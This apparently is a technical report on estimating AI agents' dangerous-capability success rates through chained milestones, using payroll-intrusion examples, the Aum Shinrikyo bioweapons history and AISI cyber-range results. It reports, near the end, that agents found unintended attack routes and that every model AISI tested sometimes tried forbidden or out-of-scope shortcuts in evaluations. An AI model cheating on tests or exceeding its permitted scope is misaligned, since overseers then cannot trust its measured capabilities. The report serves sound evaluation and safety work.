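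The check can be a program that collects every possible credential from the agent's files and transcript and tries each one on a dummy payroll record. It should run on a copy of the network, because a test login on the original could lock the account or set off an alarm. It should also ignore the agent's own reports of progress, such as a note that reads "payroll access obtained". The checker in *StateAct* (2026) is given only the task instruction and the machine, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created.

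### Finding the route that needs no credentials

The evaluator can look for a bypass by running the node-deletion test as an experiment. They set the payroll system to refuse all new logins, then have experts and the most capable available agents try to reach the goal anyway. A single success would prove that a bypass exists. If 30 attempts all failed, that would be only moderately reassuring, because the upper bound on these testers' success rate would still be 9.5% at 95% confidence.

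In this example, one expert uses a session that a clerk left open, and another uses a scheduled job that already has permission to edit records. Neither needs credentials, so the evaluator widens the milestone to "can act with the privilege to edit payroll records". After reaching this milestone, the agent still has to redirect a payment and get the change past a review.

To compare the drafts, imagine 1,000 full runs, which is more than an evaluator would normally have:

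| What the agent obtains | Runs | Runs that reach the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Working credentials with the right privilege | 60 | 12 |
| An open session with the right privilege | 30 | 3 |
| Control of the scheduled job | 10 | 1 |
| Only a password that has expired or lacks the privilege | 90 | 0 |
| None of these | 810 | 0 |

The true success rate is 16 in 1,000, or 1.6%. In 25 of the 60 runs with working credentials, the agent got them by phishing, and 5 of those 25 reached the goal. The next table shows what the evaluator would estimate from each draft of the milestone. In the third column, the second stage continues from the states the agents reached. In the last column, every second-stage trial starts with working credentials, and the agent succeeds in 20% of these trials.

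| Milestone | Runs that meet it | Estimate from the agents' own states | Estimate from starts with working credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets a working password by phishing | 25 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Holds any company password | 150 | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Holds working credentials with the right privilege | 60 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Can act with the right privilege | 100 | 1.6% | 2.0% |

"Holds any company password" gives the worst overestimate. The 90 useless passwords raise the success rate of the first stage, and the evaluator then replaces them with good ones for the second. If the second stage instead continues from the agents' own states, the useless passwords lower its success rate and the error cancels. A check that is too lenient therefore causes the largest error when the next stage uses prepared starts.

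Even with the widened milestone, the estimate is 2.0% instead of 1.6% if every second-stage trial starts with credentials, because agents do worse with an open session or the scheduled job. The evaluator needs to start 60% of the trials with credentials, 30% with an open session and 10% with the scheduled job. *AutoWebWorld* (2026) takes a similar approach to generating solutions, sampling routes that satisfy the same goal condition but leave a website in different states. If the first stage succeeds too rarely to show the proportions, the evaluator can test each kind of start separately and report a range. In this example, the second-stage success rate is 10% or 20% depending on the start, so the estimate for the whole task would be between 1% and 2%.

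A starting state can also meet the milestone but lack something the next stage needs. Jiang and colleagues assembled 1,840 candidate networks in which, according to the networks' descriptions, each break-in provided what the next one required. Their AI attacker completed the whole attack in only 1,148 of them. They mention blocked connections and missing tools as reasons an attack that works alone can fail in a chain.

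The evaluator should also check the order of the milestones. Wang and colleagues place most of their eleven milestones for simulated attacks in sequence, but they note that an attacker can obtain credentials at any stage. An agent might find a payroll password before it has access to the network. If the chain includes the milestone "is inside the network", the evaluator should make the next one cumulative, as in "is inside the network and can act with the right privilege".

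The full runs at the end test the whole design. If the agent almost never succeeds, a more capable model may succeed often enough to reveal new routes. For example, it might succeed in 20 of 50 full runs, and in 4 of those 20 it might persuade a clerk to change the bank details. In those 4 runs the model never has the privilege itself, so even the widened milestone has a bypass. The 20% bypass share may be quite different for the agent under test, but the evaluator now knows to widen the milestone again, to "can get payroll records changed", or to measure this route separately.

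### Trying to fool the check

Evaluators should test the checking program before they trust it with an agent. *CrossEnv* (2026), which describes a way to generate tasks for training agents, builds negative cases, such as a missing operation or an incorrect value, to see whether the check rejects them. For the payroll milestone, the evaluator could use these cases:

| Test case | Correct verdict |
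|---|---|
| The agent has done nothing | Not met |
| The agent has sent the false message but got no reply | Not met |
| The agent holds an expired password | Not met |
| The agent holds a working password that only allows viewing | Not met |
| The agent has written a file that claims it has access | Not met |
| The agent found a working password in an unexpected place | Met |
| The agent has an open session but no password | Met |

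A check that already passes in the starting state can give an agent credit for doing nothing. Zhu and colleagues found that 38% of the tasks in the airline section of τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, were deliberately impossible. The correct final state for these tasks was an unchanged database, so an agent that did nothing passed all of them. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) avoids this problem by running each check on the starting state and revising any target already satisfied there.

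Evidence that usually accompanies a state can also appear without it. CVE-Bench counted one kind of database attack as a success if a certain command appeared in the database's log, but the command could appear there without having run. According to Zhu and colleagues, this led to an overestimate of 32.5%. A failed login with an expired password can also leave a log entry that contains the right account name, so the payroll check should try to edit a payroll record instead of searching the log.

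Zhu and colleagues give three rules for checks on the final state. The checks should accept every state that a successful agent could produce, cover both relevant and irrelevant parts of the environment, and be complex enough that a trivial change doesn't pass. In a test of dangerous capabilities, damage to irrelevant parts of the environment should not fail the milestone, because an agent that breaks half the network on its way to the payroll system has still reached that system. The evaluator should still record the damage, because it may alert the defenders and make the next stage harder.

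It also helps if the person who writes the check did not build the environment. *Trace2World* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared automatically built copies of phone apps with recordings of the real ones. In one real app, tapping a button to disable quick payments opened a confirmation screen. The copy disabled the payments immediately, but still passed a check of the final setting. When the researchers let the system validate its own copies instead of validating them against the recordings, the share of recorded tasks that the copies reproduced faithfully fell from 91.1% to 79.1%.

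Finally, someone should try to complete the task as an agent would. For *TOOLSANDBOX* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), one person wrote each task and its milestones, and another played the agent. The milestones include both states and actions. When a user wants to send a text from a phone with no mobile service, one milestone is that the mobile service setting is on, and another is that the agent calls the contact search tool. An agent that got the number by asking the user would miss the second milestone, even if the message arrived.

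### A viable biological agent

In a biological attack, the obvious milestones are activities, such as recruiting a scientist, equipping a laboratory, producing material and spreading it. The corresponding state is possession of a viable biological agent, meaning a microbe or toxin that can still cause the intended illness. The history of Aum Shinrikyo shows that a group can carry out these activities without reaching that state.

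Before the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin in 1995, it had tried several times to use biological weapons. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, notes that the cult failed despite impressive resources, dedicated staff and high motivation. For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Yuki, Hough and colleagues interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the group to find out what had happened. Former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig led the project.

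Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that project, summarizes its findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. In 1990 the group used trucks to spray a liquid that was supposed to contain botulinum toxin near two US naval bases, Narita airport and the Japanese parliament. The project estimated total production at 450 metric tons. In 1993 the group made and sprayed another 10 to 20 tons of liquid, this time with the bacterium that causes anthrax. Neither effort appears to have made anyone ill. Bleek thinks the most plausible explanation is that the group had no harmful agent in either case.

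An evaluator using activity milestones would have recorded success at recruitment, construction, production and release. The state milestone "possesses a viable biological agent" would probably have led the evaluator to record a failure. The group had evidence of this failure, since the first liquid had no effect on mice and several members who accidentally exposed themselves stayed healthy.

The wording of the state also matters. In the anthrax attempt, the group had a strain used in vaccines, so "possesses the anthrax bacterium" would have been true, but "possesses an agent that can cause anthrax" probably would not.

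Activity milestones can make a chained estimate much too high. Suppose 90% of groups complete production, but only 10% of those end up with a harmful agent. Experts judge that a group with a harmful agent would cause illness 20% of the time. Multiplying 90% by 20% gives 18%, but the correct figure is 1.8%, because most groups that complete production have nothing harmful to release.

The case is limited as evidence because it involves one unusual group, and much of the information comes from participants' memories. Bleek also thinks the group would probably have failed at later stages even with a harmful agent. This is useful for designing milestones because it suggests that a substantial part of the task remains after a group possesses an agent.

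The success condition determines whether possession of a biological agent is unavoidable. Somebody has to have an agent to make people ill with it, but a convincing hoax may be enough to force the evacuation of a building. An accomplice may have the agent, so a safer wording is "the attackers, or someone acting with them, possess a viable biological agent".

An evaluator can't test this by having an AI system help someone make a dangerous microbe, but could instead run a supervised laboratory trial with a harmless stand-in. An independent laboratory would receive only the finished sample and decide whether it meets the condition. Written answers are weaker evidence, because a correct plan does not show that anyone could carry it out. Danzig said that a person needs "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

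### Progress that is lost, hidden or prompted

A state can stop being true after the agent reaches it. *StructAgent* (2026) labels each milestone as pending, verified or reverted. A reverted milestone still counts in a chained estimate, but a check only at the end of the attempt may miss it. The evaluator should check after every relevant change and save the state when the condition first holds. If the agent's password was due to expire an hour later, it should also expire an hour into each second-stage trial.

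The checker can't detect some progress. The agent might keep a password on an outside machine that the evaluator can't inspect, or have a kind of access that nobody wrote a probe for. *Veritas* (2026) lets a checking program return "no verdict" as well as pass or fail. If 100 runs produce 10 passes, 84 failures and 6 with no verdict, the stage rate is between 10% and 16%. Counting the unclear cases as failures would hide this uncertainty and lower the estimate.

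Checks can also stop working when the environment changes. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use, had broken because the websites had changed. This lowered one agent's measured success rate on the browser tasks by 28 percentage points. In a chained estimate, progress that a check misses has the same effect as a bypass. If a full run reaches the goal without triggering the milestone check, the evaluator has to read the transcript to find out whether the agent bypassed the state or the check failed to detect it.

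Requiring the agent to submit its progress to make it visible creates two problems. First, an instruction such as "submit the payroll password when you have found it" reveals that a password exists and is worth finding, and working out what to look for is a large part of the difficulty of many tasks. Second, submissions can miss progress, because an agent with an open session has nothing to submit, and one that has found a password may forget to submit it.

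Anthropic recommends making everything the grader checks clear from the task description, so that agents don't fail because of ambiguous instructions. That is good advice for the final goal, but applying it to milestones would reveal the route. Silent checks avoid this problem because the agent needs to know only the goal. If milestone submissions are unavoidable, the evaluator can run the full task with and without requesting them and compare the success rates. When success is rare, though, detecting anything but a large effect may take too many runs.

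### When to score only the outcome

Some tasks have no useful milestone. An agent that has to obtain $10,000 by any means could sell a service, trade, ask for donations or steal. All these routes share something like "controls an account that can receive money", but nearly every capable agent can reach that state, so it is too broad to help.

Evaluators should also stop multiplying if each round of full runs reveals a new bypass, if they can't observe the state, or if they can't prepare realistic starts for the next stage. If two or three rounds of widening have each missed a route, there is little reason to trust the next version, though there is no fixed number of revisions after which to stop.

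An evaluator who scores only the outcome reports the number of full runs and the number of successes, with an upper bound on the success rate if no run succeeded. Fifty failures in fifty runs give an upper bound of 5.8% at 95% confidence, regardless of which routes to a solution exist. The evaluator can still report how many runs reached each milestone, without multiplying the milestone rates together.

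The outcome check needs testing as well. Anthropic warns that when a frontier model fails every one of many trials, the task is usually broken. A reference solution that passes the check shows that the task is at least possible. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, but a researcher then found problems including overly strict grading and unclear instructions. After corrections and a switch to less restrictive scaffolding, it scored 95%.

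## Experiments that compare stage results with full runs

An evaluator can check a chained estimate only on tasks the agent completes often enough for full runs to measure its success rate. Højmark and colleagues made the first direct check in 2024. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, two OpenAI models long since surpassed, on ten short tasks that suited the milestone method.

### Ten tasks measured two ways

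The tasks involved running Python code, working in a terminal and solving logic and math problems. Højmark and colleagues adapted several of them from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and chose tasks in which each part depends on the result of the previous one. In the scavenger hunt, for example, the agent moves through a series of folders, and the puzzle in each text file leads to the next file. The prompt included instructions to submit results at certain points, and these submissions were the milestones.

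The agent attempted each task in 100 full runs of at most 30 messages, and each milestone in 100 separate trials. After each successful trial, the researchers saved the transcript and the number of messages left. Each trial at the next milestone continued from one of these saved runs, picked at random. An agent that used 25 messages on the first milestone therefore had five left for the rest, as in a full run.

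Under strict grading, a full run succeeded only if the agent submitted the correct value for every milestone, in order, and then the correct final answer. Under outcome-based grading, only the final answer counted.

| Task | Milestones | Chained estimate | Full runs, strict grading | Full runs, final answer only | Successes outside the planned sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 2 | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 2 of 3 |
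| Debugging program | 2 | 36.4% | 30% | 40% | 10 of 40 |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 17.6% | 20% | 25% | 5 of 25 |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 66.6% | 72% | 76% | 4 of 76 |
| Secret Santa | 3 | 31.7% | 38% | 48% | 10 of 48 |
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 39.2% | 46% | 79% | 33 of 79 |
| Food sales | 2 | 76.9% | 73% | 95% | 22 of 95 |
| Fibonacci square | 3 | 24.8% | 27% | 29% | 2 of 29 |
| Freon volume | 2 | 55.6% | 58% | 91% | 33 of 91 |
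| Repeated doubling | 8 | 95.2% | 96% | 96% | 0 of 96 |

Under strict grading, the success rate in full runs fell inside the 97.5% confidence interval of the chained estimate in nine of the ten tasks, and the two numbers never differed by more than seven percentage points. When only the final answer counted, the full-run rate fell outside the interval in seven of the ten tasks, and the chained estimate was too low in all ten.

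Two of those seven misses are narrow. The Collatz rate was 76%, and the upper limit of its interval was 75.3%. The marathon rate was 25%, and the upper limit was 23.2%. A rate measured on 100 runs is uncertain by about four points, so these two misses could be due to chance.

The last column doesn't depend on the intervals. Both gradings use the same runs, so the difference between them is the number of successes that did not follow the planned sequence. Over all ten tasks, there were 121 of these among 582 successes, or about one in five. In the scavenger hunt, they made up 42% of successes, and the chained estimate was half the true rate.

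The experiment may understate the problem. The agent was prompted for the intermediate results even in the full runs, which gave it a reason to follow the planned sequence. An agent that knows only the goal might depart from that sequence more often. Nine of the tasks also had success rates of 25% or more. A bypass that works in a few percent of runs matters far more on tasks where success is rare.

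### Seven poor starting points

Under strict grading, the chained estimate missed the full-run result only on the agent script task, in which the agent modifies a simple program, runs it and modifies it again depending on the output. The agent passed the first milestone in only 7 of 100 trials, and all seven resulting programs were poor. Continuing from these programs gave a chained estimate of 0.1%, compared with 1% in full runs. When the researchers repeated the second stage from a human-written program, the estimate rose to 4.3%.

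The first-stage rate was 7% in both calculations, so the agent must have passed the second stage roughly 1% of the time when it started from its own programs and about 60% of the time when it started from the person's. Rewording the milestone as a state would not have prevented this, because "the program contains the first modification" is true of both good and bad programs.

The researchers attribute the low estimate to the poor programs making the second stage harder. But starting from poor programs doesn't in itself bias the estimate, since an agent in a full run has to continue from equally poor ones. The small number of starting programs is a more likely cause. If one in ten of the programs that pass the first milestone were good enough to build on, a sample of seven would contain none of these almost half the time.

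The "true" rate of 1% is also uncertain, because it comes from one success in a hundred full runs. If the agent's real success rate were 0.1%, a hundred runs would produce at least one success about 10% of the time. If it were 4.3%, they would produce one or none about 7% of the time. The experiment therefore can't show whether the agent's own programs or the person's gave the better estimate.

### Why successful runs missed a milestone

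The researchers found four reasons why a run can succeed without following the milestones. They did not report how many runs each reason accounts for, so readers cannot calculate from their results how much better state milestones would have done. Their examples do show which problems state milestones could remove.

Sometimes the steps of a task can be done in any order. Someone debugging a large codebase can often start with any of several bugs, and the same is true of a bug-fixing task from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents. Describing milestones as states is not enough for these tasks, because "bug A is fixed" is a state that different solutions can reach at different points. The evaluator needs a cumulative milestone, such as "three bugs are fixed".

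A milestone may also depend only weakly on the one before. One task had a step with twelve possible answers, so an agent that had failed the earlier milestones could still guess correctly 1 time in 12. If 60 of 100 runs reached that step without the earlier result, about five of them would pass it by guessing. State milestones don't help, because an agent that guesses never has the earlier result in any form. The evaluator has to drop the earlier milestone or change the task so that guessing won't work. Guessing a password is different, because an agent that guesses correctly then has a working password and meets the state milestone.

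In other runs the agent used a method that the researchers had not foreseen. The marathon task asks how long the runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to cover the distance to the Moon at his marathon pace. The researchers expected a speed in kilometers per hour, but the model used marathons per hour, which works just as well. The milestone "Has a correct speed, in any unit" would cover both. An agent could still bypass it by dividing the distance by the length of a marathon and multiplying by Kipchoge's finishing time, without working out a speed.

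Finally, the grader missed some progress. Agents used the wrong syntax for a submission or forgot to submit, and a model can do part of its reasoning without writing it down. Some agents correctly guessed the output of a long program they had not run. Searching the agent's files and transcript would catch many of the forgotten submissions. The state "has the program's correct output" would also include the correct guesses, which "runs the program" would not. But if the model never writes down an intermediate result, the evaluator can't check for it, however the state is worded.

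### From the Bitcoin wallet to the worm

The researchers gave DeepMind's Bitcoin wallet task as their example of a task suited to the method. They could hardly imagine another way to complete it and expected milestones to give a more precise estimate than full runs.

The first milestone, downloading the software, is an action that a capable agent could skip. An agent that can program could pick a random private key, the secret number that controls the coins, and compute an address from it without any wallet software. Defining the milestone as the state "controls a private key" would cover both routes. But an agent that opens an account at a cryptocurrency exchange gets an address whose key belongs to the exchange, so even this state is unavoidable only if the evaluator rejects such an address.

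DeepMind's "Worm" task was at the other extreme. It involved a computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, which used a language model. Phuong and colleagues found it hard to define any milestones because so much depended on how that model behaved. An evaluator could define a state such as "a copy of the worm is running on a second machine" without predicting this behavior, but that state might be so close to the goal that it hardly divides the task.

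Open-ended tasks are also difficult because agents can reach the same milestone with very different code. One of METR's tasks is to build a website for playing hex chess, a version of chess on a board of hexagons. An evaluator could require working game rules before the agent starts on the visuals, but agents could still write those rules in many ways and with many web frameworks. If every trial of the second stage starts from one person's code, it tests only how well the agent finishes that person's website.

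### Estimates from expert help

DeepMind also had a fallback for milestones that the agent never passed, which Højmark and colleagues tested on the same ten tasks. Each time the agent has to act, the model generates several possible messages, 16 in this experiment. A program ranks them by how probable the model considers them, and a human expert picks the first one that seems to make progress. If the expert picks message number $i$, the evaluator multiplies the estimate by

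$$\frac{1}{i(i+1)}$$

This factor is never more than one half, even if all 16 messages would have worked. In the doubling task, the agent submits the number 1, doubles it, submits the result and so on through eight milestones. Eight factors of one half multiply to 1/256, or 0.4%, which is the estimate the experts' choices produced. The agent's actual success rate was 96%. For the freon task, the estimate was 0.2% and the actual rate was 91%.

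Adding a step that every agent can do, such as printing a greeting at the end, at least halves this estimate. In a chained estimate, such a step has a success rate close to 1, so it leaves the estimate almost unchanged.

The researchers also tried replacing the factor with the share of sampled messages that made progress. The result was much closer to the outcome-based success rate, but still below it in eight of the ten tasks. This method assumes that an agent never recovers from a message the expert considers unproductive. It also relies on the expert to recognize progress on an unfamiliar route, so unforeseen methods remain a problem even without fixed milestones.

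### Steps and completions on the cyber ranges

AISI's cyber ranges resemble the attacks that worry evaluators much more closely than these short tasks do. AISI describes the ranges as networks in which experts have arranged vulnerabilities into an attack chain, with the attacker starting from initial access. On The Last Ones, the agent has to steal credentials, move between machines and finally copy data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the 32 steps form nine milestones, which the agent passes within one continuous run.

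| Model | Average progress, out of 32 steps | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 22 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |

The figures for the two Claude models come from AISI. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which AISI tested jointly with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) gives its average progress, and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports its single completion. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives the average for GPT-5.5, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the earlier completion count. AISI later reported the higher count for GPT-5.5 and 6 completions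 in 10 attempts for the newer Mythos Preview. By July 2026, the most capable US models were reaching step 28.5 on average, according to CAISI.

The averages and the completion rates rise together, but neither can be calculated from the other. If $C_k$ is the probability that a run completes step $k$, the average number of steps is

$$C_1 + C_2 + \dots + C_{32}$$

A chained estimate estimates only the last term. An average of 22 steps could come from an agent that always stopped after step 22, or from one that completed 11 of every 16 runs (69%) and failed at the first step in the rest.

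The average also combines completed and failed runs. The first Mythos Preview's three completed runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed runs averaged just under 18. Kimi K3's nine failed runs averaged about 15, slightly below the average of 16 for Opus 4.6, which never finished a run.

The average of 22 steps out of 32, or 69%, understates the success rate of a typical step because it counts steps the agent never had a chance to try as failures. Multiplying 32 such rates gives a completion rate of about 1 in 160,000, while the agent finished 3 of its 10 runs. If every step were equally hard, an average of 22 would correspond to a success rate of 97.6% per step and a completion rate of 46%. But nothing suggests that the steps are equally hard, and ten runs are too few to test it.

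Calculating each step's success rate from the same full runs would not help either. If no run skipped a step, the product of these rates would equal the completion rate. For Opus 4.6, that product would be zero, and there would be no data on the steps after the furthest point the model reached. Only trials that start at those later steps would add information.

### Where a prepared start would have helped

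Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed it. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was weak at attacking operational technology (the computers that run physical equipment), because it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the network. Trials that began inside the control system would have tested that ability separately.

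AISI reports that the newer version was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed The Last Ones twice as often, even though that range has more than four times as many steps. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, because the designer decides how finely to divide the task.

Both counts also depend on the budget. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the ranges and found that Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. Some runs that stopped at step 18 might have gone further with more tokens. Giving every prepared start a fresh budget would make the later stages too easy. Højmark and colleagues avoided this by carrying over the number of messages left.

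### Unplanned routes through the ranges

AISI's posts about The Last Ones and Cooling Tower count steps and completions but not skipped steps. TechInformed describes the steps of The Last Ones as "largely" sequential, so an agent may be able to skip or reorder some of them. Skipping also affects what the averages mean, because an agent that jumps from step 5 to step 20 has reached step 20 but completed only six steps.

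The Last Ones would now be a good place to repeat the comparison between stage results and full runs. If the newer Mythos Preview still finishes 60% of the time, a hundred full runs would give about 60 successes. An evaluator could count how many of those successes skipped any of the nine milestones, and compare a chained estimate from stage results with the completion rate.

Agents took unplanned routes on Zero Energy, where the newest results date from December 2026. AISI reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra found attack paths it had not intentionally placed. According to Zorz, they analyzed network protocols, drew on cryptography and built or repaired their own tools. An evaluator could have fixed the misconfigured router that let an agent skip the external hosts, which would have made that stage unavoidable, but would still have had no planned sequence for the rest of the attack.

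The range was also easier than a well-defended company network in some respects. According to Zorz, no human or AI responded to incidents, a Windows security feature was disabled and software lacked the latest patches. Each of these could open a route that would be closed elsewhere, so a state that agents can avoid on Zero Energy may be unavoidable in a real company. The range also had no cloud services or real users to trick, so a real company may offer ways around a state that every route on the range passes through.

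AISI's *Incident Report* on a different cyber test makes the general point that agents "explore routes their operators did not intend". Some of these routes break the test's rules. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested tried a forbidden or out-of-scope shortcut in some of its runs. AISI reviews transcripts by hand so that these shortcuts don't inflate its published results.

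An evaluator who compares a chained estimate with full runs has to apply the same rules to both. A success obtained by searching the internet for the test's solution should not count as a bypass, because a real attacker would have no such solution to find. There is less reason to exclude a run that attacks a neighboring system the rules put off limits, because a real attacker would not follow those rules. If the evaluator excludes such runs, the chained estimate may closely match the full runs but still be too low for the attack it is supposed to represent.

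## Required states in agent benchmarks and recorded runs

Developers of agent benchmarks for everyday tasks, such as online shopping, also have to decide which steps are compulsory. In Mind2Web, a collection of tasks that people recorded on 137 real websites, every recorded step is compulsory. The agent works on saved data, and any deviation from the recording counts as a failure. *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (2026) points out that this produces false failures because web tasks often have several valid solutions. *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents* (2025) gives the example of someone who wants black shoes in size 10 and can filter by color or size first. It accepts either order when it scores a sample of 90 tasks.

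### Key nodes on live websites

In *WebCanvas* (2024), Pan, Kong and colleagues moved Mind2Web tasks to the live websites and replaced the recorded steps with "key nodes", which they define as steps that a task requires "regardless of the path taken". One task is to find top-rated upcoming adventure movies on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. An agent can start at the home page or arrive from a search engine, and it can sort the movies before or after filtering them. The key nodes are opening the right page, filtering by genre and sorting by popularity.

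A key node is meant to be a landmark in the planners' sense, but it can be an action or a state. Pan and colleagues preferred to check the page's address rather than the agent's clicks, because addresses tend to survive changes in a site's layout. For a Yelp task about parking with free Wi-Fi, the check looks for "WiFi.free" in the address. An agent passes whether it clicked the filter or typed the address. If the address doesn't show the result of a step, the check looks for a click on a particular button or text in a particular field.

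Pan and colleagues sampled 780 tasks, of which 96 had expired because the websites had changed. They dropped another 142, about a fifth of the remaining tasks, because the task was ambiguous or its key nodes were hard to define. This left 542 tasks with 2,439 checks, or about 4.5 per task. They don't report how many of the 142 they dropped for each reason.

They also tested three older models on 40 tasks. GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks when it had to predict every recorded action, and 10% when it had to pass the key nodes on the live sites. GPT-3.5 rose from 2.5% to 10%, while MindAct, a model trained on Mind2Web's recordings, fell from 10% to 7.5%. These are differences of one to three tasks, and the websites had changed since the recordings, so the comparison only suggests that exact matching counted some successes as failures.

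WebCanvas counts a task as complete only if the agent passes every key node. Pan and colleagues chose this rule because reaching the last key node was enough to show completion in only 46 of the 104 test tasks. But under this rule, a run that bypasses a key node is never recorded as a success. For example, an agent fails if it finds the right movies without using the site's sorting tool. To find out whether agents can avoid a milestone, an evaluator has to judge the final outcome separately.

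### Key nodes that agents can avoid

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may overlook some routes and so penalize correct runs. In one of their published examples, an agent could read the Yelp listings one by one to find places with free Wi-Fi, and the filter would never appear in the web address. Another task is to put all of a video game's downloadable extras in a shopping cart. Its check requires a click on one particular button, so an agent that added the extras one at a time would fail.

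Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, reused the 104 test tasks and described the key nodes as "assumed by the authors to be necessary". They had a language model rewrite the key nodes as plain steps, then corrected steps that were incomplete or too specific, such as an instruction to go straight to one link. They checked the steps against the original key nodes, but not against other ways of doing the task. Neither paper reports how many of the 2,439 checks an agent could avoid.

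In one of their tests, the agent could write a new plan after a failed attempt. When it wrote plans in a formal planning language, the share of human-written steps missing from them rose from 2.2% to 14.5%, yet the agent completed more tasks. Some of the human steps might have been unnecessary. The agent may also have already completed some of the missing steps, since the prompt told it to leave out completed steps if it kept its old plan.

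Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, criticize key nodes because they depend on the quality of the annotation and stop working when websites change. They also show that an agent can easily avoid a website's own tools. Their simple agent, which searches Google, opens a result and looks for the answer there, solved 51 of 100 tasks sampled from WebVoyager, another web benchmark. WebVoyager has no key nodes, but if an annotator had marked "uses the website's own search page" as required, this would have been wrong for many of its tasks. In their main experiments, Xue and colleagues ruled out this route by telling agents not to use Google, which changed the task.

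Some newer systems have a model choose the milestones. *OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a milestone as a necessary intermediate state, but selects them from a single recorded run. A second model then reviews whether the list is complete and strict enough, but doesn't check whether the agent could have succeeded in another way. Such a list can help judge the run it came from, but it doesn't show which states other runs must pass through.

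Simulated websites allow a better check. For *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) built ten sites that automatically record every meaningful change of state. In a typical task, the agent has to find the one bag that meets several conditions and add it to the cart. A run passes the "exploration" milestone if the last item page the agent opens before its final action is the right one. The exploration rate is the share of runs that pass, and the "execution" rate is the share of those that go on to succeed. If every successful run passed the milestone, the product of the two rates would equal the overall success rate.

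| Agent | Exploration | Execution | Product | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 47.3% | 75.0% | 35.5% | 35.7% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 43.3% | 78.6% | 34.0% | 34.4% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 49.2% | 73.9% | 36.4% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 66.3% | 86.7% | 57.5% | 58.2% |
| OpenAI CUA | 89.4% | 92.4% | 82.6% | 82.7% |
| Claude CUA | 91.0% | 93.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |

For UI-TARS, the product is 0.7 percentage points below the overall rate, which would correspond to a bypass share of about 2%. This is probably because the search results in some tasks already show enough to identify the item, so the agent doesn't have to open its page. Averaging the rates across websites could also produce small gaps. Because both rates come from the same full runs, the product doesn't help estimate how often a rare success occurs, but comparing it with the overall rate is an easy way to check for bypasses.

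### Partly ordered milestones and forbidden events

ToolSandbox allows an agent to reach milestones in more than one order. In one task, the agent has to send a text from a phone with no mobile service. Lu and colleagues give this task four milestones: mobile service is on, the agent searches the contacts, the agent calls the messaging tool, and the message is in the database. The first two can happen in either order, but both must come before the call to the messaging tool. The scoring program tries every way of matching milestones to turns of the conversation that respects this partial order, and keeps the match with the highest average similarity.

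An agent that gets the phone number from the user and matches the other three milestones perfectly would score about 0.75. In WebCanvas, by contrast, an agent that bypassed a milestone would fail the whole task. The 0.75 is partial credit, so an evaluator could not use it as a probability in a chained estimate.

The claim that mobile service must be on is better supported than the claim that the agent must search the contacts. The messaging tool returns an error when service is off, and the benchmark has only 34 tools, so an evaluator can check whether any of them provides another way to send the message. An evaluator can't check every alternative on the open web, because there is no complete list of the tools available.

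Lu and colleagues also define "minefields", events that must not happen. In one task, the agent needs the current time but has no tool that provides it. GPT-4 made up a time and used it in a calculation, so it scored zero for the whole run. An evaluator testing for dangerous capabilities could use minefields to identify runs in which the agent broke the rules, such as by looking up the test's solution.

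### State checks that accept only one solution

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two language models independently read the reasoning, actions and screenshots of every run. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including all 74 on which the models disagreed.

| Benchmark | What its checks examine | Failures audited | Valid outcome rejected | Broken task | Unclear |
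|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the computer | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | Answers, addresses and page contents | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | Database records | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | Answers found on the open web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of the runs, the check rejected a valid outcome, and in 4.7% the task was broken.

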